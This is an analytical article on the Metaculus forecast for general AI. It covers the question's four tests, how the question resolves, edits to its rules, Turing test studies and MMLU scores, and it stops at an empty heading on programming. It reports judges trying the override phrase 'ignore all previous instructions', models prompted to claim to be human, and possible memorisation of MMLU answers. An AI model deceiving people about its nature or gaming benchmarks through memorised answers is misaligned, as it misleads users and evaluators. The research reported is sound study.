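# The Metaculus general AI question: its four requirements and its forecast date

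## What the question asks and how it would be settled

One of the most cited forecasts about artificial intelligence comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and earn scores for their accuracy. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, wrote the question, which is number 5121 on the site and opened on 23 August 2020. He defined a general AI system by four tests that one piece of software must pass: a long conversation with suspicious judges, the assembly of a detailed model car, a broad set of exams and a set of programming problems. On 6 December 2026, the estimated date was 15 April 2030, based on forecasts from about 1,900 people.

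The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Forecasters state probabilities directly, rather than buying and selling as they would in a prediction market, and the site records how well each of them does. On a question about a date, a forecaster spreads her probability over a range of dates by combining up to five bell-shaped curves, and she can leave some of it beyond the last date on the scale, according to the Metaculus user guide. The site then merges everyone's forecasts, giving recent ones more weight and leaving out bots by default. The community median is the date by which the merged forecast gives a 50% chance that the question will have been settled. The interquartile range runs from the date with a 25% chance to the date with a 75% chance.

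In February 2025, Metaculus showed a median of 4 April 2030 and an interquartile range from 10 October 2026 to 18 April 2038. The forecast was skewed toward later dates, with the upper quartile eight years after the median and the lower quartile three and a half years before it. It put 1.7% of the probability after 25 December 2199. The October 2026 date has since passed with the question still open, an outcome the forecast had given a 75% chance.

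### Four requirements, one system

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, runs a market on how the Metaculus question will resolve, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the rules at length. At least some humans must be able to do each of the things on the list. In their current form the requirements are these:

- The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask hard questions in order to unmask the machine. The participants can send pictures and audio as well as text.
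- With a suitable robot body attached, and working from instructions that a person could read, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% across the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam dataset by Dan Hendrycks and others (2020).
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and others (2021). Only its first answer to each problem counts, and the program has to pass every test case.

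All four results must come from one "unified" system, so a coding record by one company's model and a robot demonstration by another's would not count together. Nor can a developer package four specialised programs as a single product. The rules give examples of what a unified system could do, such as explain how it reached an exam answer, or report its progress on the car and name the parts in front of it. Barnett adds that this is meant to exclude collections of single-task parts, not to add a test of introspection.

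That purpose is clear enough, but the threshold is not. Suppose a language model hands control of a robot arm to a separately trained network and reads back the arm's status. The model could describe the assembly as the examples require, even though a specialized network handled the screws. The rules don't limit how many networks a system may contain. They also don't address versions. Developers now replace their models every few months or faster, so one release might achieve the coding score and its successor build the car. Somebody would have to judge at the time whether the two count as the same system.

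### Three routes to a resolution

The general AI question can be resolved, or officially settled, in three ways, and the first to be completed decides it. The first is a direct demonstration in which a single system meets all four requirements. The second is a confident and credible statement by a system's developers that it can meet them. The third is a majority vote by a special committee of Barnett and two AI experts whom he picks in good faith. Only Metaculus administrators can enter the result.

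Under the second route, a developer's statement could take the place of a test. Suppose a company's newest model already has the required exam and coding scores, and the company announces at launch that the model could also pass two hours of questioning by expert judges and, with suitable robotic hands, assemble the scale-model Ferrari. If the administrators found the statement credible, nobody would have to run those last two tests. The rules define neither "confident" nor "credible".

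Such a route makes sense because, if only the exact trials counted, the question could stay open long after a system had become capable of passing them. A company gains little from assembling a hobby kit, and a properly run two-hour Turing test takes recruitment, money and staff time. However, the route could also let the question resolve on an exaggerated claim. Developers benefit from being thought first, and a claim to have met the robot requirement would be the hardest to check from outside. An administrator would probably want to see film of a robot doing comparable work before accepting such a claim, though the text does not oblige anyone to ask for it. Metaculus can later correct a resolution that was wrong on the information available at the time, but that wording may not cover a claim that looked sound when it was made and was later discredited.

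The committee has more power here than in the site's other well-known question about general AI. That question, number 3479 (the weak question), opened in January 2020 and concerns the first "weakly general" AI system. It has four easier requirements, none involving a robot. Under its rules, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, the author and two experts vote only when people dispute whether a system qualifies. In the general AI question, the three committee members could in principle resolve the question by vote without a demonstration or a developer's statement. Two votes make a majority, so Barnett would need to persuade only one of the two experts he had chosen, though they could also outvote him. The rules do not specify who convenes the committee or what happens if Barnett is unavailable. The nearest precedent is the Resolution Council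 that Metaculus appoints for some important questions, on which it may replace a missing member.

The question resolves to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities, provided that the system later turns out to qualify. The day of the vote or the demonstration does not affect this date. If a laboratory publishes a report on a new model in March, outside researchers put the model through the four tests in the autumn, and Metaculus accepts the result in December, the question resolves to the day in March. This fits the site's general practice for "when" questions, in which forecasters predict the date of the event and scoring can come much later. Moderators can also move the effective closing time back to a point when the answer was still uncertain, so that nobody earns points for forecasting what is already known.

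Backdating is straightforward when the March report describes everything the system can do. It is harder if the report covers conversation, exams and code, and someone discovers in the autumn that the same model can run a robot, because one of the four capabilities then became public months after the system did. The phrase "the system and its capabilities" suggests the autumn date, but a reader could argue for either. The case is plausible because developers release models before they have fully explored them.

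The question could also end without a date. Metaculus marks a question "ambiguous" when the facts stay unclear, as they might if witnesses disagreed about how a Turing test had gone. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them. In either case forecasting stops and nobody receives a score. In its guide, Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators try to follow the written text wherever a reasonable reading allows. If a source that a question relies on disappears, they can usually replace it with a functional equivalent. For the car, the rules already allow an equivalent model, so the question does not depend on one manufacturer's kit staying on sale.

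### How the requirements changed after the question opened

The question opened in August 2020, but its current text must have been written later. Hendrycks and his colleagues published MMLU that September, and the rules specify a "circa-2021" model car. APPS came out in May 2021, so the coding requirement reached its present form at least nine months after forecasting began. The original text must have measured performance on exams and programming in some other way, or not at all.

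One Metaculus web address for the question contains the words "stronger operationalization", apparently left over from a former title. To operationalize an idea is to turn it into something that can be checked, and the phrase suggests that Barnett's question began as a stricter version of the one from January 2020. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, an essay from May 2022, says that the site's "AGI (artificial general intelligence) question" had major ambiguities that could have prevented a resolution, and credits Barnett with proposing ways to remove them. The essay does not say which of the two questions it means. If it means the general AI question, and if Barnett's proposals introduced the new datasets, the question was rewritten between May 2021 and May 2022.

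A later edit made the exam requirement easier. In the Manifold copy, a system needs a 90% average over all the MMLU subjects and at least 75% in every one. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, an entry in an online reference on AI risk, preserves the Metaculus page as it stood on 15 March 2026, when only the average was required. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a system that scored 60% in one of them would fail under the older wording but pass under the newer one if it averaged a little over 90.5% in the other 56.

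Neither copy gives a reason or date for the change. The link for the model car in the March 2026 copy leads to a web page archived on 9 January 2025, so someone revised the requirements on or after that date. We can only guess whether the same revision removed the 75% minimum. A minimum in every subject makes the outcome depend on the worst part of the dataset, including any faulty questions there, which would have been a reasonable motive for removing it.

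Metaculus warns in its guide that changing an open question can harm the scores of people who forecast on the old meaning. It considers a clarification most appropriate when the question has not been open long, when the criteria conflict, or when new detail fills a gap without substantially changing the meaning. Replacing a vaguer requirement with a specific exam could count as filling a gap. Dropping a pass mark is harder to describe that way, because it allows systems that the earlier text excluded. Still, a forecaster who expected the robot or Turing test requirement to be met last would have had little reason to change her date.

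Because of the edits, the medians from late 2020 and late 2026 are forecasts for somewhat different questions. A single day's median may also combine forecasts made before and after an edit, since a forecast stays in force until its owner revises or withdraws it. Recent forecasts get extra weight, which reduces the influence of older ones.

### Two questions that have both gone by "AGI"

The change of wording that has misled the most people was to the title of the weak question (Anthony, 2020), which used to ask about "artificial general intelligence" outright. Metaculus later renamed it *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, but its web address still has the old phrase. An address of the general AI question also contains the phrase, reading "date of artificial general intelligence" in the copy that Longterm Wiki holds. Somebody who follows an old link or searches for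 the Metaculus AGI forecast can land on either question.

The mistake matters because the weak question has had a much earlier forecast date. The Decoder, a technology news site, once ran a headline about human-like AI by 2026. The article itself explained that Metaculus has two forecasts and that one concerns a weaker form of general AI, but a reader who stopped at the headline would have taken the easier question's date for the arrival of something human-like. *Less Noise, More Truth*, a Metaculus article promoting the site's methods, still uses the label "AGI". It says that one of the site's most cited questions asks when AGI will arrive, but does not give the question's number. When an older essay or news story quotes "the Metaculus AGI date", readers can tell which question it means by the number, 5121 or 3479, or otherwise by the requirements, since only the general AI question includes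 a model Ferrari.

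## The two-hour adversarial Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a conversation test for machines in 1950. In its usual form, a judge types messages to a person and a computer that both try to appear human, and the computer passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing suggested a five-minute conversation, while the general AI question requires two hours.

According to the wording preserved on Longterm Wiki, a system must be able to "reliably pass" the test. The conversation works like one in an ordinary messaging app, so participants send audio as voice notes rather than talking on a live call. Judges are told to ask "interesting and difficult questions, designed to advantage human participants". One demonstration is enough, and a sufficiently similar test can replace the exact one, as long as Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed.

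Pictures would help the judges a lot. A judge could ask each participant to photograph a spoon lying across a keyboard, and then again from the other side. A person can do that in a minute, but a computer would have to generate two photographs consistent with each other and with anything it had already said about its desk. In its voice notes, it would have to keep the same voice and plausible background noise for two hours.

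The question uses the word "reliably" but requires only one demonstration. Perhaps the system must be able to pass dependably, and Metaculus accepts one good test as enough evidence of that. But one success proves little if the organizers can keep trying. A system that passes one test in four has a 94% chance of passing at least one out of ten. The text doesn't require a developer to report the other nine, although an administrator could refuse to call a test well designed if the failures had been kept secret.

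The wording also sets no pass mark, so the organizers decide whether a computer that fools three judges out of ten has passed. They also choose the number of judges, who need no particular expertise. The two-hour length could mean that each judge talks to the computer for two hours, or that eight judges talk to it for fifteen minutes each.

### Barnett's stricter definition

In July 2022 Barnett, who by then considered his 2020 definition out of date, filled most of these gaps in a separate question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), for which the median stood at 10 May 2029 in October 2025. The administrators of the general AI question don't have to follow its definitions, but they are the best guide to what its author would accept. The three adjectives in the title have these meanings:

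- In a "long" test, the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- In an "informed" test, every judge has an expert-level understanding of current AI and of how it fails. So does every confederate, the name for a human participant whom the judges compare with the machine.
- In an "adversarial" test, the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, and the confederates try in good faith to show that they are human.

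The last definition goes beyond the general AI question, which gives instructions only for the judges. A confederate who types one-word answers can make the AI seem more human by comparison. Barnett wanted everyone on the human side to understand that they fail together if the AI passes, and the administrators would try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. His question is less demanding about media than the general AI question. It allows any format that permits natural language, so a text-only test could qualify.

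Under Barnett's criteria, the AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates.

Suppose a test has ten judges and five human confederates, and each judge ranks the six participants from most to least human. Twenty percent of five is one, so a judge counts in the AI's favor if she ranks it above at least one person, which means anywhere but last. The AI fails only if six or more judges rank it last. If five judges rank it fifth and the other five rank it last, it passes, even though every judge ranked at least four of the five people as more human.

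If the judges cannot tell the participants apart and rank them at random, each has a one in six chance of putting the AI last, and the AI fails only about once in 410 tests. Even if each judge correctly puts the AI last half the time, three times the rate for guessing, the AI still passes 62% of the time. At 70% accuracy, it passes 15% of the time.

The AI's chance of passing depends heavily on the number of confederates. With only one, the AI has to seem more human than that person to half the judges, and an AI that nobody could tell from a human would pass a ten-judge test only 62% of the time. More confederates make the test easier, so an organizer who wanted the AI to pass would recruit five. Barnett's 2022 test has strict rules about who takes part, but its passing score is quite lenient when there are several confederates.

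### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A much older bet also uses two-hour conversations. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager. *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002) puts the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

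The rules appear in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per interview. A trial therefore has 24 hours of interviews, and a full session has at least three trials. The judges must not know the people they interview, even by reputation. The computer and the people may all invent life stories. The people may not use a computer to enhance their intelligence. This rule matters more now that anyone can ask a chatbot to draft a reply.

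The computer passes only if at least two of the three judges declare it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. This test is stricter than Barnett's 2022 rule. If all the judges gave the same ranking, with the computer third out of four, it would pass under his rule because it outranked one of the three people, but it would fail under the rules of the bet. The bet's general rules do not include a method for combining the results of the three trials.

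Neither Kurzweil nor Kapor had won their bet by October 2025. At that time, forecasters on another Metaculus question, Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. After a chatbot named Eugene Goostman drew publicity in 2014 for having passed a Turing test, Kurzweil posted a transcript to show its weaknesses and did not ask Kapor to concede. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

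### What the experiments have found

The evidence is much stronger now. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at UC San Diego, tested large language models in Turing's three-party format and released their first results in 2025. Their full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), includes a later experiment with longer conversations.

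The participants in the first experiments were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge had two chat windows side by side, one for the person and one for the machine, and up to five minutes to question both. Messages were limited to 300 characters. Across 1,023 games, the typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

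Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With only some background information and a basic instruction to convince the judge, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could catch a weak machine. Judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time.

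Five minutes is arguably too short. Jones and Bergen therefore ran 396 further games of exactly 15 minutes, with 205 participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. With one human opponent per game, both language models' scores would meet Barnett's 2022 pass mark. But the games lasted only an eighth of the required time, everybody communicated by text, and the judges were ordinary members of the public.

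The effect of the extra time is hard to predict. In the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages did no better. LLaMa had the same persona in both experiments with Prolific participants, which allows a rough comparison across lengths. It won 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones. That drop could easily be chance, but it is in the direction a skeptic would expect. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a two-hour conversation would have about 175 messages, giving the machine far more chances to contradict itself.

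The judges' questions probably made the test easier for the machines. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen caution that skillful judges may simply have been more likely to try these tactics. Still, judges told to unmask the machine would use them more often than judges making small talk.

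*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports on much longer sessions, held in Finland in May 2026. The 36 text-only games were played in Finnish and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Each participant judged one pair while also answering another judge's questions. In the final verdicts, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model (ChatGPT 5.2), and three were undecided. The researchers had predicted that using Finnish would expose the model, because it has less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs sharply from the formal written language.

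In 23 assessments, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two. They did better when they asked about known weaknesses of language models.

Although these games were long, the typical judge asked only five questions in the whole session, so the conversations were thinner than the 15-minute ones in the American study. The software also told the model roughly how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue for the judges. The 36 verdicts are too few to show that judges were merely guessing, because the margin of error includes an accuracy of about two-thirds. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, a standard that is easier to meet in a small study.

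Voice has been harder for machines. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, for *Human or Machine?*. Nearly 400 listeners then judged these recordings and others of two people talking. They took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but they spoke with a mechanical rhythm, misplaced stress and few of the breaths and hesitations of ordinary speech.

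This is a poor result for the audio part of the requirement, but less serious than it looks. The systems date from 2025 and had to answer aloud in a live conversation, whereas the general AI question involves audio files, which a machine can prepare before sending. When Li and colleagues used speech software to produce dialogues from written scripts, listeners found them more human than the output of most of the live systems, though still less human than real people. In other respects the experiment was easier for the machines, because the recordings usually lasted between 20 and 60 seconds and the listeners could not ask questions.

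None of these studies recruited expert judges, and their evidence on expertise conflicts. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. In the voice study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. But general familiarity is a weak substitute for the expertise Barnett had in mind in 2022, since a researcher who tests models for a living would know many more tricks than a frequent chatbot user. The studies also didn't let participants exchange pictures. A current model could plausibly pass a two-hour text test with lay judges, but there is little evidence on whether it could pass with experts who can demand photographs and voice notes.

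### Refusals and admissions

Some forecasters think that commercial chatbots will fail the test because their answers to certain questions give them away. A chatbot may respond with a lecture on safety when asked how to make a chemical weapon, and it will normally admit to being an AI when asked. A judge who knows this can identify the chatbot in about a minute, however intelligent it is.

But those are product behaviors, which a developer or user can often change with instructions. Barnett's 2022 definition assumes the AI has been told to pretend to be human. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news article on the American study, Jones calls it "relatively easy" to prompt the models to pass. A system can also refuse a request while staying in character, since a person asked for a nerve gas recipe would probably say she had no idea or ask why anyone wanted to know.

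Bergen was more cautious in the same article, suggesting that the models could appear human but might not be able to work out for themselves how to do so. The Finnish experiment weakens this point. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt for the imitator. The resulting prompt called for incomplete sentences, memory lapses, some sarcasm and a flat claim to be human if anyone asked. The researchers used it and added only the instruction about length.

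Systems do not always follow instructions, though. Li and colleagues told some of their voice systems not to mention what they were, but still had to discard recordings in which a system revealed it was a machine. A judge with two hours can try dozens of jailbreaks, and the machine has to resist every one. The objection therefore applies mainly to chatbots in their standard form. A developer who wanted a chatbot to pass would have to train or prompt it to stay in character under pressure, which seems feasible but could take some work.

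### Abilities that the machine must hide

A machine can also fail by being too capable. If it multiplies two twelve-digit numbers in a second, or answers equally well on Byzantine tax law and organic chemistry, the judge will know it is a machine. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, criticizes the Turing test for requiring deception and discouraging high intelligence. Jones and Bergen's data support this criticism, since judges were especially accurate when they chose a participant as human because of something the participant did not know.

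The general AI question makes no allowance for this, and its author evidently intended the test to favor the humans. It is also easier for a machine to hide an ability than to acquire one. Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' messages to make the timing more natural, and the persona prompt hid much of what else could have given the machines away. GPT-4.5 had far more knowledge than any undergraduate, yet judges picked it as the human over the undergraduates 69% of the time.

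Two hours would make it harder for a machine to keep passing as human. A machine that claims to be a bus driver from Leeds has to decide what such a person would know about hundreds of subjects, and keep its answers consistent. A judge can return to a topic an hour later, or approach it from another angle. Failing in this way would be weak evidence about the system's intelligence, but it would still count under the rules. The requirement could therefore keep the question from resolving even after machines have surpassed people at everything the judges ask about.

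### Whether anyone will stage the test

It is also unclear who would organize the test. Researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article from an AI research center at the University of Cambridge. Developers prefer tests they can run automatically and repeat with each new model. They may also dislike the publicity. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models", and a company that sells a trustworthy assistant gains little by showing how well the assistant can deceive people.

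A university department could afford to run the test. One trial under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 hours of the human candidates' time, so a session of three trials takes 126 hours. At $200 an hour, the participants would cost about $25,000, and recruiting experts and preventing cheating would cost more. Universities have run the best text experiments so far, without a developer organizing them, and Jones and Bergen have called for tests of an hour or more and for expert judges.

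Academic tests lag behind the technology. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 between the two American experiments, which shows that a model can pass one test and become unavailable before anyone gives it the next. This is a problem for the general AI question because the same system must also build the car and pass the exams. A developer could help by keeping the model available, or avoid the problem by credibly stating that the system could pass.

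The bet could also provide a qualifying test. Any member of its three-person committee can call for an early session by raising the money for it, although the Long Now Foundation need not hold more than two before the final one. The rules schedule the final session for 2029, shortly before the general AI question's median date of April 2030. It would use only text, so even if Kurzweil won, Metaculus administrators would have to decide whether a test without pictures or sound was "sufficiently similar" to the one in the question.

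## Exam questions across many subjects

Anyone can test a model on the exam requirement without judges, by downloading the MMLU dataset, putting its questions to the model and comparing the answers with the key. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), students gathered the questions by hand from free material online, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The 57 subjects range from abstract algebra to world religions, at levels from elementary school to professional. Some subjects appear at more than one level, such as high school and professional psychology.

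Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The test has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject. In one high school mathematics question, which uses invented units, four daps are worth seven yaps, five yaps are worth three baps, and the system must say whether 42 baps equal 28, 21, 40 or 30 daps. The answer is 40, because 42 baps make 70 yaps. A professional medicine question describes a man's blood results after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged vessel would explain them.

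People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They based this on the scores of 95th-percentile candidates in the real exams, such as about 87% in the medical licensing exam, and made an "educated guess" where they had no figures.

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. It got 69% in US foreign policy but only 26% in college chemistry, and it did worse in elementary mathematics than in college medicine. When asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, it answered 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, scored slightly higher overall, at 48.9%.

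### The mean and the old floor

The required 90% is a mean "across all tasks", which most naturally means that each subject has equal weight. A laboratory could also average over all the questions, which would give Professional Law, with 1,534 questions, about nine times the weight of Virology, with 166. A system that scored 70% in law and 92% in every other subject would pass with a mean of 91.6% by subject but fail with 89.6% by question.

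The old floor of 75% in every subject was much harder to meet than the required mean of 90%. A system that scores 92% in 55 subjects, 65% in College Chemistry and 60% in Virology has a mean of (55 × 92 + 65 + 60) ÷ 57, or 91.0%, but misses the floor in two subjects. Its scores in those two could both drop to 35%, not far above guessing, before the mean fell below 90%.

### From 44% to 93%

The best MMLU score in June 2022 was 67.5%, far above the range that forecasters at the company Hypermind had predicted, according to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4.

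In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU. Google's *Introducing Gemini* called it the first model to outperform human experts on the test, though it beat the experts' estimated score by only 0.2 points. The result relied on a method in which the model wrote out its reasoning many times and gave the majority answer if enough of its attempts agreed. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, noted that it scored 83.7% with ordinary prompting. The public could not use the model yet, and ITPro's *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race* reported that it would be released the following year.

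The first public model to pass 90% was therefore either Gemini Ultra, once Google released it in early 2024, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the stronger claim because it reached 90.4% without voting over many attempts. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, it was given five worked examples and wrote out its reasoning before answering. This result depends somewhat on the prompt, since the comparison table in OpenAI's *simple-evals* lists the same model at 88.3%. o1-preview scored 90.8% in September 2024 with OpenAI's own simple instructions and no examples.

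Mai and Liang of Stanford had tested earlier models under uniform conditions and found scores up to five points below the developers' figures. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, compared with the 86.4% its developer reported. Mai and Liang's prompts made the models answer immediately with a letter, which disadvantages models that do better when they write out their reasoning. The general AI question doesn't specify a prompt, so a developer may choose a favorable one.

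Later models have passed by a wider margin. In OpenAI's table, o1 scores 91.8% and o3 scores 93.3% at its highest setting. OpenAI stopped adding models to the table in July 2025. By then, MMLU could no longer distinguish well between the strongest models, and researchers had moved on to MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question and more emphasis on reasoning. By September 2026, MMLU-Pro had nearly reached the same point. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first, at 92.38%, and the testing company has since archived the benchmark.

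### Mistakes in the answer key

MMLU contains many mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. The experts searched for each question's original source, compared the source's answer with the answer key, and then used their own judgment. If they couldn't find the source, they looked for evidence in textbooks and on government websites. They counted a question as flawed if its wording or options were unclear, if none or several of the options were right, or if the key marked the wrong one.

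Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are flawed, including 1.42% with the wrong answer marked as correct. Virology was by far the worst subject. Of its 100 questions, 57 were flawed and 33 had the wrong answer marked as correct, often on simple points such as what a pandemic is. They suspect that whoever extracted the questions from a virology textbook mismatched the answers. In other subjects, an econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include, and a logic question has two equivalent formulas, only one of which is marked correct.

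The experts agreed with each other less on Virology than on College Chemistry, so the Virology figures are less certain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.67 for Virology and at least 0.92 for College Chemistry.

A system that always gives the true answer is marked wrong on every question whose answer key is wrong, which limits its score. The table shows this limit for the five subjects in which Gema and colleagues compared models, along with the best score among ten leading models from 2023 and 2024. All figures are percentages.

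| Subject | Sound questions | Wrong key | Other flaws | Highest score for an accurate system | Best of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 43 | 33 | 24 | 67 | 60 |
| Logical Fallacies | 74 | 3 | 23 | 97 | 93 |
| College Chemistry | 75 | 21 | 4 | 79 | 65 |
| Professional Law | 82 | 2 | 16 | 98 | 75 |
| Human Sexuality | 83 | 2 | 15 | 98 | 94 |

In Virology the limit is 67%, well below the old floor, and reaching it would require full credit on the 24 questions with other flaws. Four of those have no right option and four have several, so the system would have to guess which one is marked correct in the key. The other 16 are unclear. An accurate system would score roughly 50% to 62%, depending on how many of the unclear questions it interpreted in line with the key. The best model's 60% is near the top of that range.

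Virology has 166 questions, and the experts did not check 66 of them. An accurate system could reach 75% in the whole subject only if at most eight of those 66 had a wrong key. That is very unlikely, because eight of 66 is 12%, and 33% of the questions in the random sample had a wrong key.

College Chemistry has only 100 questions, and the experts checked them all and found 75 sound. A system that answered all 75 correctly would only just meet the 75% floor. If it missed one, it would need a lucky guess on one of the four questions that are unclear or have no right option.

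The old floor therefore required near-perfect performance in chemistry, and to reach 75% on the Virology sample, a system would have had to agree with the key on at least eight questions where the key was wrong. None of the ten models met the floor in either subject. The laboratories' results for later models are overall averages, so they don't show that any has met it since. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* also reports that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects, but this doesn't show o1's lowest score.

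The models know more virology than their low Virology scores suggest. On the 43 sound questions, the ten models scored between 86% and 93%. Newer models also do well on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of experts' questions about practical laboratory problems. Each question has four to ten statements, and a system must judge all of them correctly to earn credit. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, while the model described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored 52%.

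The errors matter much less for the mean. An accurate system would score about 95% to 97% on the whole test if it guessed on questions with no right option or several right options, and got between a quarter and all of the unclear ones right. This leaves enough room above 90%, but it also means o3 was already within a few points of the highest score a system could get through accuracy alone.

### Questions that models may have seen before

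The questions and their answers have been online since 2020, and language models are trained on large amounts of text from the internet. A model that has memorized the answers can score well even if it couldn't answer new questions on the same subject.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorized the questions with their answers. Memorized text is highly predictable to a model, so if GPT-3 had memorized them, it should have done best in the subjects whose questions it found most predictable. They found no such pattern. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported that about 0.6% of the MMLU questions had appeared in the training data, too few to affect the score much.

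The evidence from 2024 is more worrying. In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that some models, given only the text of an MMLU question, produced the original answer options word for word. The Microsoft researchers then built a replacement test with 10,000 secret questions. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU.

Most of that 14.6-point gap probably has other causes. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions, and in many of them they replaced one option with "None of the other choices". This change alone lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.5 points. Rephrasing the questions and shuffling the options, which should not affect a system that knows the answer, lowered it by only 1.9 points. But these questions were new, so GPT-4o was less likely to have memorized them. When Zhao and colleagues made the same changes to MMLU, GPT-4o's score fell further, which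 suggests some memorization.

Gema and colleagues found another possible sign that models had learned the answer key. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones. However, most of the flawed questions in those two subjects have several right options rather than a wrong answer in the key, so a model could match the key without having seen it.

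The exam requirement has no rule against training on the test, unlike the forecasts Metaculus took over from Hypermind, which excluded any model trained specifically on MMLU data. A model that has seen the test answers in training can therefore still pass, though the pass may be less meaningful. Under the old floor, a model that had memorized the answer key's errors in Virology could even have passed where an expert who answered correctly would have failed.

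### Whether the requirement is met

Under the question's current wording, AI has met the exam requirement. Several public models had passed 90% by early 2025, and o3 passed by enough that modest changes to the prompt would not have put it below the threshold. The system that eventually builds the car and passes the Turing test will need its own qualifying score, but running 14,000 multiple-choice questions is cheap, and a current leading model would almost certainly pass.

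"Expert-level" is a fair description if it refers to exams. The estimate of 89.8% combines the results of strong candidates in many fields, each taking the exam they had studied for. Hardly any individual could match it across law, medicine, physics and accounting. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the human figures come largely from real exams, while the models are scored against MMLU's faulty answer key.

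But much of the test covers non-expert material, including elementary mathematics, 14 high school subjects and a miscellaneous category with questions on pop culture. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the questions for difficulty from 0 to 9, it rated nearly a third below 4. With four options per question, a system that can answer 87% of the test and picks at random on the rest will average about 90%. A practicing lawyer or doctor also has to work out which questions to ask and answer them without a list of options.

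## Programming problems at interview level

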